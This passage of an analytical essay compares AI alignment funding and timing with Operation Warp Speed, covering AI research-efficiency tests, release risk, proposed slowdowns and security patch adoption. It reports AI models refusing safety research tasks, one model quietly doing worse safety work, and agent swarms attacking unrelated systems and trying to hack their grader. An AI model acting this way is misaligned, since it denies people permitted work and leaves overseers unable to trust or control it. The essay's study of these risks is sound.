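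Researchers can only experiment on models that exist, so many methods could share a mistake that makes them all fail on much more capable models. The Alignment Project partly guards against this by asking for work on two different problems, which UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out: designing AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions, and stopping systems that do. A monitor that blocks suspicious actions can still work if training has failed to give a model the right goals. But a model that could deceive both its trainers and its monitors would defeat both kinds of method.

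Economists could use a long record of past successes and failures to estimate how much risk vaccine candidates shared. Alignment has no such record, so nobody can say how much risk its approaches share. A funder should therefore often prefer an unfashionable approach to another version of a popular one, even if experts think the unfashionable one is less likely to work.

### Can AI replace scarce researchers?

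Experienced researchers take years to train. Few people work on verifying how others use AI chips, for example, so a project with a large budget couldn't hire many experts at first. Alignment is less short of willing people. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for its 60 grants, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026). The project could probably have used more money well, although the number of applications doesn't show how many were good.

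AI can now do part of the work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments in AI research, using eight new tasks such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested planned each experiment and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced AI chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two on each task, worked with the same coding model under the same limits, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the AI models with the best human attempt.

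The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. At that efficiency, a model needs about 17 hours of chip time to reach a score that takes an expert 40. An average run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months.

This bears on Soares's argument because the model took less time to complete a series of experiments in which each could build on the last. AI may therefore shorten serial research as well as add researchers. Buying more chips would not shorten serial research. As Jaffe and Sherburn explain, extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but researchers still need extra time to use the results of one round to plan the next.

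Money may buy some of this speed. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, it became 38% more efficient but cost 53% more. The plausible range for the efficiency gain included zero, so this is weak evidence.

The tasks were much easier to check than most alignment research, because each had a clear score that usually took less than ten minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts always had the score, so they might have slowed down without it too. Still, alignment researchers usually work without such a score.

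Models were also worse than the best experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. Early on, the strongest human researchers measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but none of the human submissions did either. About 92% of them tuned or combined existing methods. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to give humans or AI a reason to invent something, so these results don't rule AI out for the discoveries Soares has in mind.

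The tasks also came with the problem already chosen. Baig and colleagues used their 92 pairs of safety proposals to test how well AI chooses what to work on. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with 77% for human researchers. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. For now, AI seems much better at pursuing a well-defined safety problem than at deciding which problem matters.

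Models also may not do their best on safety research. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused to do one of Jaffe and Sherburn's eight tasks. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four models the kind of coding work they might do inside an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They confirmed no sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to take part. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

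A model that openly refuses a task causes some delay, because a person or another model has to do it instead. Hidden poor work is more serious, because people may rely on it. Checking the work takes skilled people, who were already the scarce resource.

AI can also speed up the research that makes models more capable. If it speeds up that work more than it does safety research, dangerous abilities will arrive sooner relative to defenses against them. Capability research may benefit more, since a better score on a benchmark is easier to recognize than a safer model.

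### When early release puts the public at risk

Under Warp Speed, companies made vaccine doses while trials were still running. This put money at risk, but the companies could destroy the doses if a vaccine failed. Releasing an AI model while its safety tests are still running could hurt people before the results come in, and most of them, unlike volunteers in a vaccine trial, would not have agreed to the risk.

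The break-even rule for overlap can include this danger. Let H be the harm to other people if the model turns out to be unsafe. Early release then pays when

p × T × D > (1 − p) × (C + H)

Suppose that releasing a model early saves one month, that a month's use of a safe model is worth $1 billion, and that the money the company loses if it has to withdraw the model is small enough to ignore. If the company is 95% sure that the model is safe, early release is worthwhile only if the harm an unsafe model would cause is below $19 billion. If that harm is $300 billion, the company would have to be about 99.7% sure. These numbers are invented, and they assume that another month of testing would reveal the danger.

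In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could control a network of hijacked computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident suggests that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still evaluating it, so delaying its release doesn't remove all the risk.

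Outside testers often get little time. The nonprofit METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for its September evaluation. METR used five tasks and looked mainly at whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic, and did not try to assess whether the model was aligned.

Comparing ten working days with the FDA's two months of follow-up is a little unfair, because side effects take time to appear in a body, while testers can run many copies of a model at once. More staff and computing power can therefore shorten AI tests, but they couldn't have shortened the vaccine follow-up. Still, some problems may appear only when millions of people use a model, just as severe allergic reactions to Pfizer's vaccine became clear only after the trials.

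Defenders of early release can also point out that a developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it, which a doctor can't do with an injection. This is a good argument for a gradual release to a small group. It doesn't apply to a model with downloadable weights, because the developer can't recall the copies.

Starting the tests earlier is a safer kind of overlap. In September, Amodei announced a plan for outside evaluators to work inside Anthropic and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. If they find a problem halfway through training, the company loses some of its work, but nobody outside it has used the model.

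### Slowing development to gain time

Unlike vaccine makers, who couldn't slow the spread of the virus while they finished their trials, AI developers can slow the danger down, because its speed depends partly on their own decisions.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He said that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that the incident with OpenAI's agents had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, he explained, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

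Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress. Some agreements of this kind raise legal problems, so they need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

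Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman said publicly that they shared his concern, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). Earlier that month, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer.

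Even if AI companies agree in public that they should slow down, one that does so alone loses customers to its rivals and may do little to delay the danger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. A binding rule for all the companies would remove the disadvantage of slowing down first.

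President Trump rejected the idea the day after Amodei's essay. He said the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be some guardrails but said critics were raising dangers that wouldn't happen. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump's allies also consider the companies' warnings exaggerated or self-serving. A leading company does stand to gain from rules that hold back its competitors. That is a reason to examine the details of Amodei's plan, but it doesn't explain why employees and scientists at several competing companies share the worry.

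The objection about China is stronger. If only American companies slow down, they may use up their lead and then face the same risks with less influence over what happens. Some people who take those risks seriously also fear that a partial slowdown would mostly hold back the more cautious developers. Unused computing power could pile up and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterward.

Delay also harms people, as Amodei describes. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and slower AI progress could mean that other people miss a cure in the same way. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports serious efforts at restraint but accepts that restraint could at some point no longer be worth the downsides, even while some danger remains.

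Critics on the other side think Amodei asks for too little. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, but he called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international deal. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

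The two men disagree mainly about how long the remaining research will take. If the longest piece takes a year or two, a modest slowdown among democratic countries might be enough. If Soares is right that some pieces take decades, that slowdown would provide only a small part of the time needed, and an agreement with China would be essential. Since nobody knows how long the research will take, it makes sense to try for both the slowdown and the agreement.

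Reaching such an agreement would be very hard, but so would making AI safe without one. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* argues that people who readily take on enormous technical challenges in alignment give up too easily on political ones. It also argues that coordinating a slowdown is not obviously harder than making extremely powerful machines safe before anyone else builds dangerous ones.

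A slowdown and early spending also depend on each other. Governments can't enforce limits they can't check, so a slowdown needs verification tools, which hardly anyone has paid for yet. The extra months also help little unless researchers have the staff and equipment to use them.

### Defenses that people don't install

Like the vaccines, a finished defense protects only those who adopt it. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI models, according to The Next Web. The operators of each affected site then had to install the fixes or have a hosting company do it.

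News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before sites were repaired. Organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but SC Media UK reported no mass attacks. The lack of reported mass attacks is encouraging, but it doesn't show that most sites had installed the fixes, because attackers may have been slow.

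Better figures on how quickly patches are installed come from Heartbleed, an older flaw that researchers disclosed in April 2014. It was in OpenSSL, software that many websites use for encryption. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that the flaw had affected 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular. Two days after the disclosure, 11% of those encrypted sites were still vulnerable. Patching stalled after about two weeks, and 3% were still vulnerable almost two months after the disclosure.

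Most of the protection therefore came within days, from operators who were paying attention. The rest needed more than a free repair. When Durumeric and colleagues wrote to operators of systems that were still vulnerable, the rate of repair rose by almost half. Reminders had similarly helped people who were willing to be vaccinated, and they cost a government little. They do less for an organization that has no technical staff, or has old equipment it can't safely update.

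The move to quantum-resistant encryption is slower because it replaces methods that are built into products everywhere. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. The standards agency NIST asked for replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. The US government aims to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035, almost two decades after the search began.

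One part of the change went much faster. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, reported that the new encryption protected nearly 2% of connections to its network in March 2024. By late October 2025, it protected more than half of the traffic from human users. Few of those users had decided to switch, since Google had turned the protection on by default in its Chrome browser in April 2024 and Cloudflare had already added it on its side of the connection.

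Google did this four months before the standard was final. The final version was incompatible with the draft, so Google had to replace the draft in a later update. As with the F-35, the overlap led to some rework, but updating a browser costs very little compared with rebuilding an aircraft.

A few companies can make such a change for billions of people, but not for a factory's control system or a bank's old software, which somebody has to find, test and perhaps replace. The digital signatures that prove a website's identity also take longer, because browser makers, website operators and the organizations that issue the signatures all have to change.

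The deadline may arrive sooner than planners expected. The Record reported that in the week of 30 November 2026, US officials urged a faster switch from current encryption because of unpublished discoveries about it, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". More money can pay for engineers and new equipment, but it can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded and may be able to decrypt later.
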